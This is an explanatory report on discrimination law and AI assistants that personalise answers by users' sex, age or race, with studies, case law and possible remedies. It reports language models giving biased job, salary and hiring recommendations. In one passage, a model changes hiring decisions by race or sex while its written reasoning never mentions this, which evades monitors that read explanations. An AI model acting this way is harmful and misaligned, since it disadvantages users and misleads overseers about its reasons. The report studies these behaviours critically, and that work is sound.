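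In the best-known study of job recommendations, published in 2023, Salinas, Shah and colleagues asked early, now outdated versions of ChatGPT and Llama to suggest jobs for people of different sexes and nationalities. Both models consistently suggested lower-paid work for Mexicans and more often suggested secretarial work for women. In *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi gave several mid-sized open models 332,044 real job postings and asked them to choose between an equally qualified man and woman for an interview. Most models favored men, especially for better-paid jobs, and they chose women less often for male-dominated occupations. The forced choice may exaggerate the difference, since a recruiter could usually interview both.

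ChatGPT shows similar patterns when it writes or rates job documents. In *Age and Gender Distortion in Online Media and Large Language Models* (2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan had ChatGPT write résumés for people with men's and women's names. It made the women younger and less experienced, and when it rated résumés, it gave older men the highest scores. ChatGPT had to invent these careers, and it would have less to invent for a user who supplied her own work history. A 2023 study found that when ChatGPT wrote reference letters, it described men more in terms of ability and leadership and women more in terms of warmth.

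Newer models have replaced most of those in these experiments. In tests by Weeber and colleagues, which included salary advice, outright statements of identity had the strongest effect, so ordinary users may see smaller differences. The field audit by Wang and colleagues found significant differences by sex on only a few topics, which did not include college majors.

If an employment agency's assistant produced the same results, the law would treat them differently.

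| Result | Would it be steering? |
|---|---|
| More secretarial jobs for women | Yes, if the agency's assistant used sex |
| Lower-paid jobs for Mexicans | Yes, as national origin discrimination |
| Men favored for better-paid vacancies | Yes, and also a refusal to refer women |
| Lower salary figures for women | No, but probably another form of discrimination |
| Lower figures for a female Hispanic refugee | No, and a plaintiff would first have to separate the traits |
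| Younger, less experienced résumés for women | Not in itself, but likely discrimination if the agency sent them to employers |
| Warmer, less forceful references for women | Not in itself, and the harm would be hard to prove |

The salary results fall under a different part of the agency clause, which forbids an agency "otherwise to discriminate" against anyone. If an agency tells a woman to ask for less pay than a man, it has given her a worse service, even if it sends them both to the same job.

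These answers assume that the assistant responded to the protected trait. If it responded to something neutral, such as a career break, the plaintiff would need a disparate impact claim. Workday argued that Title VII and the disability law do not allow such claims against employment agencies, and Judge Lin did not have to decide the question. An agency might therefore face less risk from neutral criteria than an employer using the same software.

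### State rules on hiring tools

California's Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's employment discrimination rules, adopted regulations on automated hiring that took effect on October 1, 2025. They cover any computational process that makes or helps make a decision about an employment benefit, including screening résumés and directing job ads to particular groups. The rules define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one, and they require employers to keep data from these systems for four years. Evidence that a company tested for bias, or failed to, is relevant to claims and defenses. If the assistant belonged to an employer or someone acting for it, the stored records could help Claire with the difficulty of rerunning a conversation.

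Connecticut's governor signed a broader AI law, SB 5, on May 27, 2026. Since October 1, an employer there can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by saying it used an automated tool, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. The state's human rights commission may consider evidence of bias testing, but testing doesn't automatically protect a company. The law covers technology whose score, ranking or recommendation is a substantial factor in an employment decision, and duties to notify applicants begin in October 2027. The ban on this defense probably changes less than it seems to, because federal law already made employers responsible for work they delegate. It may mainly help by preventing companies from spending months litigating the point.

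Connecticut's definition would cover a recruiter's chatbot that ranks applicants, but normally not an assistant that advises Claire on her own job search, because the assistant's recommendation affects her decision to apply rather than an employer's decision about her.

New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, but a state audit in December 2025 found the city's enforcement ineffective, as Mills reports. The required audits compare results by sex, race and ethnicity but not by age, so a tool could pass and still have the age bias that the 15,000 people in the Workday collective allege.

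## Would European and British law decide these cases differently?

If Claire asked her question about credit cards in Brussels or London, she would probably have a better case than in most of the United States, because European and British law cover services in general and still allow claims based on effects alone. But she could be worse off there if the assistant had used her age instead of her sex.

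### Direct and indirect discrimination

The European Union legislates on discrimination mainly through directives, which member states must turn into national law. The most relevant to Claire is *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004), which forbids sex discrimination in goods and services and was at issue in the *Test-Achats* ruling on insurance.

Under this directive, a business discriminates directly if it treats someone less favorably, on grounds of sex, than another person "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". The word "would" means Claire could compare herself with an imaginary man, so she would not have to find Daniel.

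The motive for treating people differently does not matter. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of pension age swim free, which meant women from 60 and men from 65. Peter James and his wife were both 61, and only he had to pay. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for him although the council had meant to help people on low incomes. In the United States, *Johnson Controls* set a similar rule for policies that openly classify people by sex.

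A business can rarely justify direct discrimination. The 2004 directive lets a business serve only one sex if it has a legitimate aim and the restriction is appropriate and necessary. That exception can allow a women's shelter, but it would hardly cover recommending a worse card to women.

Indirect discrimination in European and British law is close to disparate impact in American law, but the company has more to prove. If a neutral practice puts one sex at a "particular disadvantage", the company has to show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. That includes looking for a less harmful alternative, which an American company can leave to the plaintiff.

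European courts have no four-fifths guideline. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a British rule that required two years in a job before a worker could claim unfair dismissal. The EU's top court suggested that this gap was, at first sight, too small to indicate sex discrimination. The women's rate was 89% of the men's. Claire's figures would be stronger evidence, because the equivalent ratios are 75% and 70% in the worked examples of the income and same-answer versions.

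### What the laws cover

| Trait | Work (EU) | Goods and services (EU) | Services (Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Sex | Covered | Covered, except media content, advertising and education | Covered |
| Religion | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Age | Covered, but employers can justify some differences | Not covered | Covered for adults, with wide exceptions |

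The European Commission proposed a directive in 2008 to fill the gap for age and religion, but it needs the unanimous agreement of the member states, which were still deadlocked in 2025. National laws can protect people more than the directives do, and many cover these traits.

The EU employment directives cover "vocational guidance", as does Britain's Equality Act 2010. If an assistant suggested reception work to Claire and analyst work to Daniel because of their sex, she could argue that it had provided vocational guidance, even if it had no link to any employer. Title VII would probably not help her in that situation.

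### Is a chatbot's answer media content?

The 2004 directive does not apply to "the content of media and advertising". A developer would argue that its assistant's answers are content it supplies to the public. The directive's history gives this argument some support. According to the European Parliament's *Equal treatment between women and men* (2004), a committee wanted the directive to cover advertisements that set out the terms on which people can get goods and services. The final text makes no exception for such advertisements, so the legislators apparently chose a broad exclusion.

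Claire has the better argument, though. She objects to getting worse service than a man would, not to anything the assistant published. If all text counted as media content, a bank could discriminate freely by giving its advice in writing. The developer's argument would be more plausible if the assistant were summarizing the news.

The answer may also depend on where Claire lives. Country reports titled *Goods and services (Directive 2004/113)* explain that Belgium's Gender Act does not exclude media content or advertising, and that Danish law has similarly broad coverage. The report on Romania finds that its law keeps the exclusion, so Claire would still face the dispute there, though she could avoid it in Belgium.

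The directives on race and on employment have no media exclusion. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose rulings are not binding, found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex in choosing which Facebook users saw job ads.

### Electricity meters in Roma districts

In the leading European case on proxies, CHEZ, a Bulgarian electricity company, placed electricity meters 20 feet or more above the ground in districts where most residents were Roma, and below seven feet elsewhere. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in one of the mostly Roma districts but was not Roma, complained that she could not read her meter.

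In *CHEZ* (2015), the Court of Justice of the EU held that the race directive protected her too, because it forbids treating people badly on certain grounds, whoever suffers as a result. The court relied on *Coleman*, in which an employer treated a woman badly because her son was disabled, as EU Law Analysis' *Racial discrimination collateral damage* (2015) explains. The same reasoning should help Daniel if the model mistakes him for a woman.

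Although CHEZ's rule referred to districts rather than ethnicity, the court held that it would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or maintained it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents. A practice is neutral only if it relies on factors "different from and not equivalent to the protected characteristic". If a model uses a first name only as evidence of sex, the name is arguably equivalent to sex, unlike a salary.

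The word "maintained" would help Claire against a developer that found the difference in its own audit and released the model anyway. If nobody knew about the difference, the developer could argue that no one decided anything, citing another passage under which ethnic origin must have "determined the decision" to treat people worse. Claire would reply that the model chose her card and that her sex determined the choice. The court has not settled which argument is right.

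European law also makes discrimination easier to prove. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the company must prove there was none. In *CHEZ*, such facts included the company's use of high meters only in Roma districts and its failure to support its claims about tampering, which it said were "common knowledge". The court added that a company's refusal to disclose information must not defeat the directive's purpose. In *Danfoss* (1989), an equal pay case, it held that an employer with an opaque pay system had to justify that system once a woman showed that women earned less on average across a fairly large number of employees. A language model is at least as opaque, so a good audit might be enough to shift the burden of proof to the company.

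Even if CHEZ was concerned only with tampering, the court considered the high meters very hard to justify. Other electricity companies had found different solutions, and most of the residents had done nothing wrong. Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity* reports that the company agreed to lower the meters before the Bulgarian court's final judgment.

The court also rejected a Bulgarian rule that required harm to a person's "rights or legitimate interests". A developer therefore couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody has a right to good advice about credit cards. The court was interpreting the race directive in *CHEZ*, but the sex directive defines direct and indirect discrimination in almost the same words.

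### Britain's Equality Act

The Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination by anyone who provides a service to the public, whether or not they charge for it. Under the Act, giving someone a service of lower quality than usual counts as failing to provide it. This suits Claire's complaint better than most American statutes do, because she can argue directly that her advice was worse.

The Act raises a similar media problem because it exempts "content services", which broadly means supplying or editing material for electronic networks. The exemption protects the editorial choices of broadcasters and online publishers, but a developer could argue that the definition also covers chatbots. A court would then have to decide whether personal advice is an editorial choice.

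Direct discrimination means treating someone worse "because of a protected characteristic", and the Act doesn't require the victim to have that characteristic. In *Chief Constable of Norfolk v Coffey* (2019), a police force rejected an officer because it wrongly believed her hearing loss would soon stop her from doing the job. The Court of Appeal upheld her claim for discrimination based on a perceived disability. Daniel's claim is therefore stronger in Britain than in the United States, where courts have disagreed about whether mistaken guesses count.

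*Essop v Home Office* (2017) is especially useful to people claiming indirect discrimination by software. Black, minority ethnic and older civil servants passed a promotion test much less often than their colleagues, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that they did not have to explain the difference. Claire would still have to identify a practice, such as a scoring rule or the use of one standard answer, but she would not have to explain why it disadvantages women.

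Age is different because a business can justify even direct discrimination if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Financial services also have a broad exception, so a British bank may treat adults differently by age, but if it uses age to assess risk, it must rely on relevant information from a reasonable source.

### Guessed traits as sensitive data

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), can make the guess itself unlawful. Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* explains that the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveal race, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation, among other things. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent. The list, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, does not include sex or age.

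The ban covers inferences. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' anti-corruption declarations, the EU court held that the name of someone's partner can be sensitive data because it may reveal sexual orientation. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains that the same applies to any data liable to reveal a listed trait indirectly. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* quotes the court's phrase for this, "an intellectual operation involving deduction or cross-referencing". If an assistant records in a profile that a user is probably Asian because of a remark about miso soup, it has created sensitive data. The court held in a 2023 case against Meta that the information need not be correct.

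A guess that Claire is a woman is ordinary personal data. But her chats about maternity clothes may reveal a pregnancy, which is health information. A company that uses those chats to choose her card could break data protection law even if Daniel gets the same card.

The law is less clear if the guess exists only in the model's activations, where researchers might detect it with a probe. If the ban covered every text from which someone could deduce a trait, almost any long conversation would contain sensitive data, so the courts will probably have to set a limit. The GDPR also lets people request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, so Claire could obtain her saved memories and profile without suing.

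These rules may change. The Council of the EU announced on October 21 that national governments had agreed on a negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Their position would let companies develop and run AI with personal data without consent, on the basis of a "legitimate interest" (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). It keeps the existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). A wider exception for sensitive data in AI has been more controversial, and Latvia objected to it in drafting comments to the Council. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027.

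### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's 2024 AI Act resembles product safety law more than discrimination law. It applies to companies that offer AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. It does not define discrimination or give Claire a right to compensation.

The EU AI Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which must meet standards for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These include AI for hiring and credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Classification depends mainly on a system's intended purpose, so a bank's assistant that evaluates Claire's creditworthiness probably qualifies, while a general assistant that compares credit cards does not.

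The EU AI Act's general starting date remained August 2, 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026). But an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), postponed the high-risk rules for hiring and credit to December 2, 2027. Systems on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly.

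The amendment also makes audits easier. Privacy law usually prevents companies from recording anyone's ethnicity, which makes it hard for them to check whether they treat ethnic groups differently. The amendment lets developers and deployers of any AI system use sensitive data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic data, would not work. They must delete the data afterward. The amendment does not require such tests for ordinary assistants. It also lets public bodies that enforce equality law obtain documents that companies have to keep under the AI Act.

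Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by inferred race or religion. A voice assistant that inferred callers' race from their voices could violate this ban, but an assistant that inferred it from typed messages would not.

### Does European law fit generative AI?

Legal scholars disagree about how well this body of law suits generative AI. Nardocci (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Anti-Discrimination Law*, argues that AI discrimination is distinctive because the machine supplements the human role and sometimes takes the lead. Other critics point out that a model can demean a group with stereotyped images without disadvantaging anyone in particular. They add that outsiders cannot inspect the system and that the AI Act deals mainly with systems that score people. *Generative AI and Non-discrimination Law in the EU* (2025) notes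 that the Act contains some provisions on discriminatory uses of AI. One proposed reform would make developers and deployers jointly liable, so a victim could recover the full loss from either.

Other scholars think existing law can do more. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argued in 2023 that lawyers too readily treat algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination. In their view, much of it is direct discrimination, because the law requires no intent and some criteria that seem neutral are inseparable from a protected trait.

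The critics seem right about stereotyped images, because there may be no individual victim. Claire's complaint fits the law much better, because she can identify both a comparator and a loss. Repeated runs average out the variation in a model's answers to the same prompt, and under *Essop* and *Danfoss* a claimant need not find the cause inside the system. Some critics' argument that this variation makes discrimination impossible to trace is therefore less convincing.

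Bringing a case is still difficult. In a report on 2021 to 2025, the European Commission concluded that giving people effective recourse "remains a considerable challenge". Public equality bodies may be better placed than individuals to sue. In *Feryn* (2008), the EU court found that an employer's public statement that it would not hire Moroccans was direct discrimination, although no rejected applicant had complained. Where national law lets an equality body sue without a victim, it could try to rely on a counterfactual audit with simulated users.

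### The four versions compared

The European and British answers below assume that the exclusions for media content and content services do not apply.

| Version | United States | EU and Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Stated sex | Unlawful for a lender dealing with an applicant; otherwise depends on state law | Direct discrimination |
| Guessed sex | The same, with a dispute over intent | Probably direct discrimination |
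| Income | Usually lawful; possible claims in places such as New Jersey | Indirect discrimination unless the company justifies it |
| Same answer | Usually lawful; possible claims in the same places | Possibly indirect discrimination, and hard to justify |

The largest difference is in the income version. Sparing people from rejected applications is a legitimate aim, but in Europe the company, rather than Claire, would have to show that a pre-approval check could not achieve it. In the same-answer version, the company would have to explain why it did not simply ask about spending.

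On age, however, American law is stricter. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act would probably bar an American bank's assistant from steering a 63-year-old applicant to a more expensive card because of age. The EU directives leave age discrimination in lending to national law, and a British bank could probably rely on the exception for financial services.

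## How could an assistant tailor answers without discriminating?

A rule against ever using sex or age would make assistants worse at some tasks. A woman who asks which cancer screenings she is due for needs a different list than a man does, and a 12-year-old who asks about drinking games should not get an adult's answer. A developer therefore has to let the assistant use these traits in some answers while keeping a user's sex out of credit card recommendations.

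### Requests, medicine and minors

Tailoring is easiest to justify when the user asks for it. An assistant wrongs nobody by suggesting memoirs by women engineers to a user who requests them. But someone who mentions being a woman while asking about cards has not asked for a card for women. Weeber and colleagues found that models tend to change their answers when users state their identity outright, so developers need to train models to distinguish a mention from a request.

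Medicine provides the clearest cases where a user's sex matters even if the user hasn't asked for a tailored answer. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration lowered women's recommended dose of the sleeping pill zolpidem from 10 to 5 milligrams for the standard tablet, because women clear the drug from their blood more slowly. This is a group average, like the life expectancies in *Manhart*, and some women clear the drug faster than some men. Using this average is easier to defend because people can't measure their own clearance at home, and too high a dose can leave them unfit to drive the next morning. For the credit card, the assistant can ask Claire how much she spends, which makes her sex irrelevant.

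Tailoring answers to race is harder to justify, even in medicine. A common formula for kidney function used to multiply the result by 1.159 for Black patients, which made their kidneys look healthier and could delay a transplant. In 2021, specialists recommended dropping the adjustment, but a model may still have learned it from older texts.

The law sometimes requires different treatment for minors. Online services need a parent's consent before they collect personal data from children under 13. Since January 2026, California has also required companies that run companion chatbots, when they know a user is a minor, to take steps against sexually explicit material and to remind the user to take breaks.

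### How ChatGPT estimates age

A company can't follow such rules without some idea of who is a child. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active and how their use changes over time. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics they discuss. The estimate can override a date of birth given at sign-up, and when the estimate is uncertain, the system defaults to the safer experience.

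According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT now automatically switches users to a separate version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. This version limits graphic violence, doesn't allow romantic roleplay, and shows no ads. When a user seems to want a homework shortcut, it can suggest studying step by step instead.

An adult who is placed there by mistake keeps the account and gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. The verification company Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both. OpenAI says that Persona deletes these within seven days, that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate, and that it stops predicting the user's age afterward. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many misjudged adults object less to the extra step than to handing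 over more personal details to correct the chatbot's mistake. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reports that OpenAI has called ID checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one.

The error rates are only partly public. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. OpenAI's descriptions give no rate for adults classed as minors, which matters because adults probably far outnumber minors. If 100 of 1,000 users were minors and the system also misjudged 5% of the adults, it would put 88 minors and 45 adults into the teen version, making about a third of its users adults.

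Common Sense Media's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how well it detects teenagers who are logged out or lied about their age. Safeguards can also fail when a user is correctly classified as a teenager. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) describes a test in which an adult posed as a 13-year-old on an account linked to a parent's and discussed self-harm. The parent's account received no alert, even after an hour, though some other safeguards worked.

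### Why age laws mostly allow it

Most age discrimination laws protect older people or adults. The American credit statute, for example, protects only applicants old enough to sign a contract. The EU directives do not cover age in services.

A dispute is most likely in California, because *Candelore v. Tinder* let adults challenge a price based on age. A 25-year-old kept in the teen version could argue that it is a worse service. OpenAI would reply that protecting children is a strong reason and that verification is quick. That reply is weaker for someone who has neither a camera nor an ID, or whose account isn't eligible for verification, which OpenAI says varies in availability. A problem could also arise if the system misjudged the age of disabled adults more often, for example because they kept unusual hours or used simpler language. Disability claims under the Unruh Act don't always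 require intent, and OpenAI's descriptions don't break errors down by group.

### Withholding the label

The simplest remedy is to withhold the trait from the model. A bank can remove sex and first names from the customer data it passes to its assistant. This takes little work and prevents the version of Claire's case in which the model is told her sex, unless she mentions it herself. But the model still receives the rest of the conversation.

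In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues took more than 34,000 real conversations from people who had reported their own age, sex, ethnicity and other traits. They added questions about salary, benefits, medicine, law or politics to the end of each conversation, then compared the answers of three open models across groups.

Where salary recommendations differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. In the other areas, at most two answers in 50 differed. Two individual conversations could produce salaries $20,000 apart. The topic of the earlier conversation, for example a job search or travel, predicted the advice much better than the user's group did.

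The models also seemed to have little information about who was asking. A much larger model, Kimi K2.6, guessed users' traits from their conversations. It did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of the seven traits, sex and English proficiency.

A model that can't identify a group has trouble acting on it, which mostly helps a developer worried about disparate treatment. Hiding labels still doesn't make answers equal, because the topics users discuss differ somewhat between groups. Part of the gap therefore remains, and it could count as disparate impact. Most of the variation in answers has little to do with groups, and discrimination law gives no remedy to someone who gets a lower figure because they asked about travel last week. A developer could reduce both problems by leaving old chats out when a user asks about pay or credit.

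### Telling the model to ignore identity

A developer can also leave the information in and tell the model to ignore it. Such instructions work well in simple tests. In the mortgage experiment, for example, an instruction of this kind removed the racial gap in approvals.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in signs of race or sex. They tried four instructions, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. With short hiring prompts, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared when the researchers added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, its location and text from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the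 top 10% of candidates. These gaps always favored Black and female candidates.

For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded, had gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included Meta's company description and they answered yes or no. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also required a selective choice.

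Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, but neither appeared in its written reasoning. A company that monitors its assistant by reading its explanations would have missed every case.

A developer therefore can't test an instruction once and assume it will work inside every deployer's system prompt. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* found that telling Mistral to ignore demographics sometimes even moved its movie recommendations further toward the stereotype.

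Training changes the model itself rather than its instructions. In OpenAI's name replays, four models were much less biased after their final training stage than before it. Another approach changes how the model produces its answer. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) found that when a user mentioned an irrelevant identity, models retained the relevant facts but gave worse answers. Its method substantially reduced this loss of quality while still letting the answer's style adapt to the user. The experiments covered only stated identities and did not include large commercial systems.

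### Editing the model's internal representation

A third remedy changes the activations inside the model. Karvonen and Marks first averaged the activations for prompts about white and Black people, and did the same for men and women. The difference between two averages gives a direction u along which the groups differ. While the model runs, they replace each activation v with

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

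where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along that direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Suppose the average is 4 for men and −2 for women, so that b = 1. A reading of −2 becomes 1, and so does a reading of 4. Everyone then looks the same along this one direction, and the rest of the activation stays as it was.

The edit reduced every measured gap in the four open models to below 2.5 percentage points. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college alumni group, such as Morehouse's or Georgetown's, although the researchers had found the direction using other texts. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. Setting the reading to zero instead of the midpoint badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

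This seems to conflict with the scripted conversations in which Neplenbroek and colleagues mostly failed to push models toward "no information". But they added a pattern learned from greetings that stated no identity, while the midpoint edit removes whatever separates two groups, which may be easier.

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* tested a similar edit on conversations that only hinted at the user's identity. In Qwen3-8B, the edit at its strongest setting lowered the share of race-associated movies by 9 to 13 percentage points, while an edit in a random direction changed almost nothing. On another measure, based on the movies' plots, the edit had up to 9.2 times the effect of an instruction.

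The edit was less precise than this suggests. In 18 tests with clues to two traits, recommendations tied to the targeted trait fell significantly in seven, and recommendations tied to the other trait stayed the same in only three of those seven. Removing race from Qwen3-8B in conversations that also hinted at age reduced age-related recommendations almost as much as race-related ones. The researchers warn that removing age could take away suitable recommendations for children, and they describe the edit as a diagnostic tool that is not ready for use in products.

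Only someone with access to a model's activations can make such an edit, so a bank that rents a closed model would need the developer to make it. The edit would also have to apply to questions about credit cards but not to questions about zolpidem.

### Showing users the profile

Neplenbroek and her co-authors argue that users should know when a model infers their identity and control whether that inference affects the answers. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues built a chatbot with a dashboard that displayed the model's running guesses about the user's age, sex, education and socioeconomic status, and let the user change them. The technical basis is fairly sound, since pushing a model toward an identity the user had stated worked well in the scripted conversations.

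ChatGPT's settings already show whether it treats the user as under or over 18, though the user needs a selfie or an ID to change this.

A display like this helps most when the guess is wrong. Daniel could see "woman", correct it and ask again. Claire would see "woman" and have nothing to correct, because her problem is how the model uses an accurate guess. She would need a button that removes sex from the decision, or one that shows what the assistant would have recommended without it. A written profile can also create a legal problem in Europe, where a recorded guess about race or health is sensitive data.

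### Repairs that use race or sex

The remedies described so far are meant to stop a trait from affecting the answer. A developer may instead want to equalize results between groups, which American law can restrict.

Suppose an assistant recommends the no-fee card when it estimates the chance of approval at 60% or more, and fewer women than men reach that figure. The developer closes the gap by lowering the cutoff to 52% for women. A man and a woman who both have a 55% chance now get different recommendations because of their sex, which is disparate treatment under *Bostock*, whatever the motive. In 1991, Congress expressly banned a version of this in employment: employers may not adjust test scores or use different cutoffs by race or sex.

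The federal government took the objection further on April 24, 2026, when the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's original AI law. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, the department claims that liability based on "statistics alone" forces companies to consider demographics when they engineer their systems. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* quotes the complaint as covering both "building and using" a model. Colorado repealed the law within three weeks, so this case may never produce a ruling on the point.

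Defenders of group-aware repairs, such as the legal scholar Pauline Kim, respond that considering race while building a fair model is not the same as treating anyone differently by race when the model makes a decision. *Ricci v. DeStefano* offers some support. The Court ruled against the city that had discarded its exam, but said employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. In 2023 a federal appeals court also upheld a Virginia high school's new admissions policy, which never used applicants' race, although critics said the school had adopted it to change the racial mix. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision.

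The distinction is persuasive for testing, since a developer who measures a gap has not yet treated anyone differently, but it is weaker for training. Suppose a developer penalizes a model during training until women and men get the no-fee card equally often. The finished model may never use anyone's sex, yet some men will get a different card because the developer wanted a particular balance. Those men could cite *Feeney* and argue that the developer chose the model "because of" its effect on them. The developer would answer that nobody was entitled to the earlier version.

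The midpoint edit is easier to defend, even though researchers need group labels to calculate it. It is meant to make sex irrelevant to the answer, as a ban on disparate treatment requires, and it sets no target for how many women should get each card. In the hiring experiments, it would mostly have helped white and male candidates. Neutral fixes, such as asking everyone how much they spend, are even safer.

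### A workable test before release

A useful test would cover the questions people actually ask, in the setting where they ask them. For a card adviser, it could have five parts.

1. Write several hundred matched questions for which the better answer is known, and include the deployer's real system prompt and typical account data.
2. Signal identity in several ways. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels. As its title indicates, a model that passes with one may fail with another.
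3. Separate the label from the writing by assigning labels at random, as Choukhmane and colleagues did.
4. Put the same questions to real users' accounts, with their consent.
5. Convert each difference into a harm, such as dollars lost or wrong medical advice, and look at individual questions as well as averages, because opposite differences can cancel out.

The simulated part can be very precise. With 20,000 answers for each label, the margin of error for a card that the assistant recommends about half the time is roughly one percentage point. Real users are more expensive. For an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap, the test needs

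n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

people in each group, almost eight times as many women or men as Wang and colleagues had for each chatbot.

A developer could set the threshold for harm by the loss to the people affected, not the average loss, because the law protects individuals. Suppose the label "woman" raises the share of $6,000 spenders who get the fee card from 50% to 55%. The average loss is 0.05 × $35 = $1.75, but one woman in 20 loses the full $35. The developer could also apply stricter limits where the sector laws do.

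| Subject | If the label changes the answer | If the writing changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Movies, recipes, hobbies | Fix it if the answer is worse or demeaning | Monitor it |
| General money, health and career advice | Fix it above a set loss, unless the trait is medically relevant | Look for a neutral alternative |
| Credit, housing, insurance and jobs | Delay release for any reliable loss | Justify it in writing or replace it |

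Insurance needs an exception for prices that state law lets companies base on sex or age, but not for the quality of explanations. Passing the test would not guarantee that an assistant is lawful, because courts have not adopted these limits. Deployers would also have to repeat the test when the model, system prompt or memory system changes.

### What the developers publish

OpenAI comes closest to this kind of test with its name replays and the fairness evaluation listed in its GPT-5.6 system card. But *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* acknowledges that the original study treated gender as binary, covered four racial and ethnic groups and dealt mainly with English. OpenAI has also begun to publish evaluations for users under 18, on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. These measure whether teenagers get suitable protection, but they don't test whether the system misjudges some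 adults more than others.

Anthropic's 2025 system cards reported results on BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a short story leaves out who did something. BBQ measures fairness to the people in the story, not to the user. Anthropic requires Claude's users to be at least 18 and lets them read and edit a summary of what Claude has stored about them.

Google lets people turn off Gemini's use of past chats or hold temporary chats. When it connected Gemini to users' Gmail, photos and search history in January 2026, it said the assistant would aim not to make unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health. This aim covers inferred characteristics, which most privacy settings do not address, but Google did not publish how often Gemini still makes such assumptions.

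None of the three companies appears to have published a field audit of its own users, an estimate that separates the effect of a demographic label from the effect of the user's writing, or stricter limits for credit, housing, insurance and jobs. Wang and colleagues had to recruit strangers for their field audit, but a developer could invite its own users, and it already has the memories and settings that would help explain any difference.
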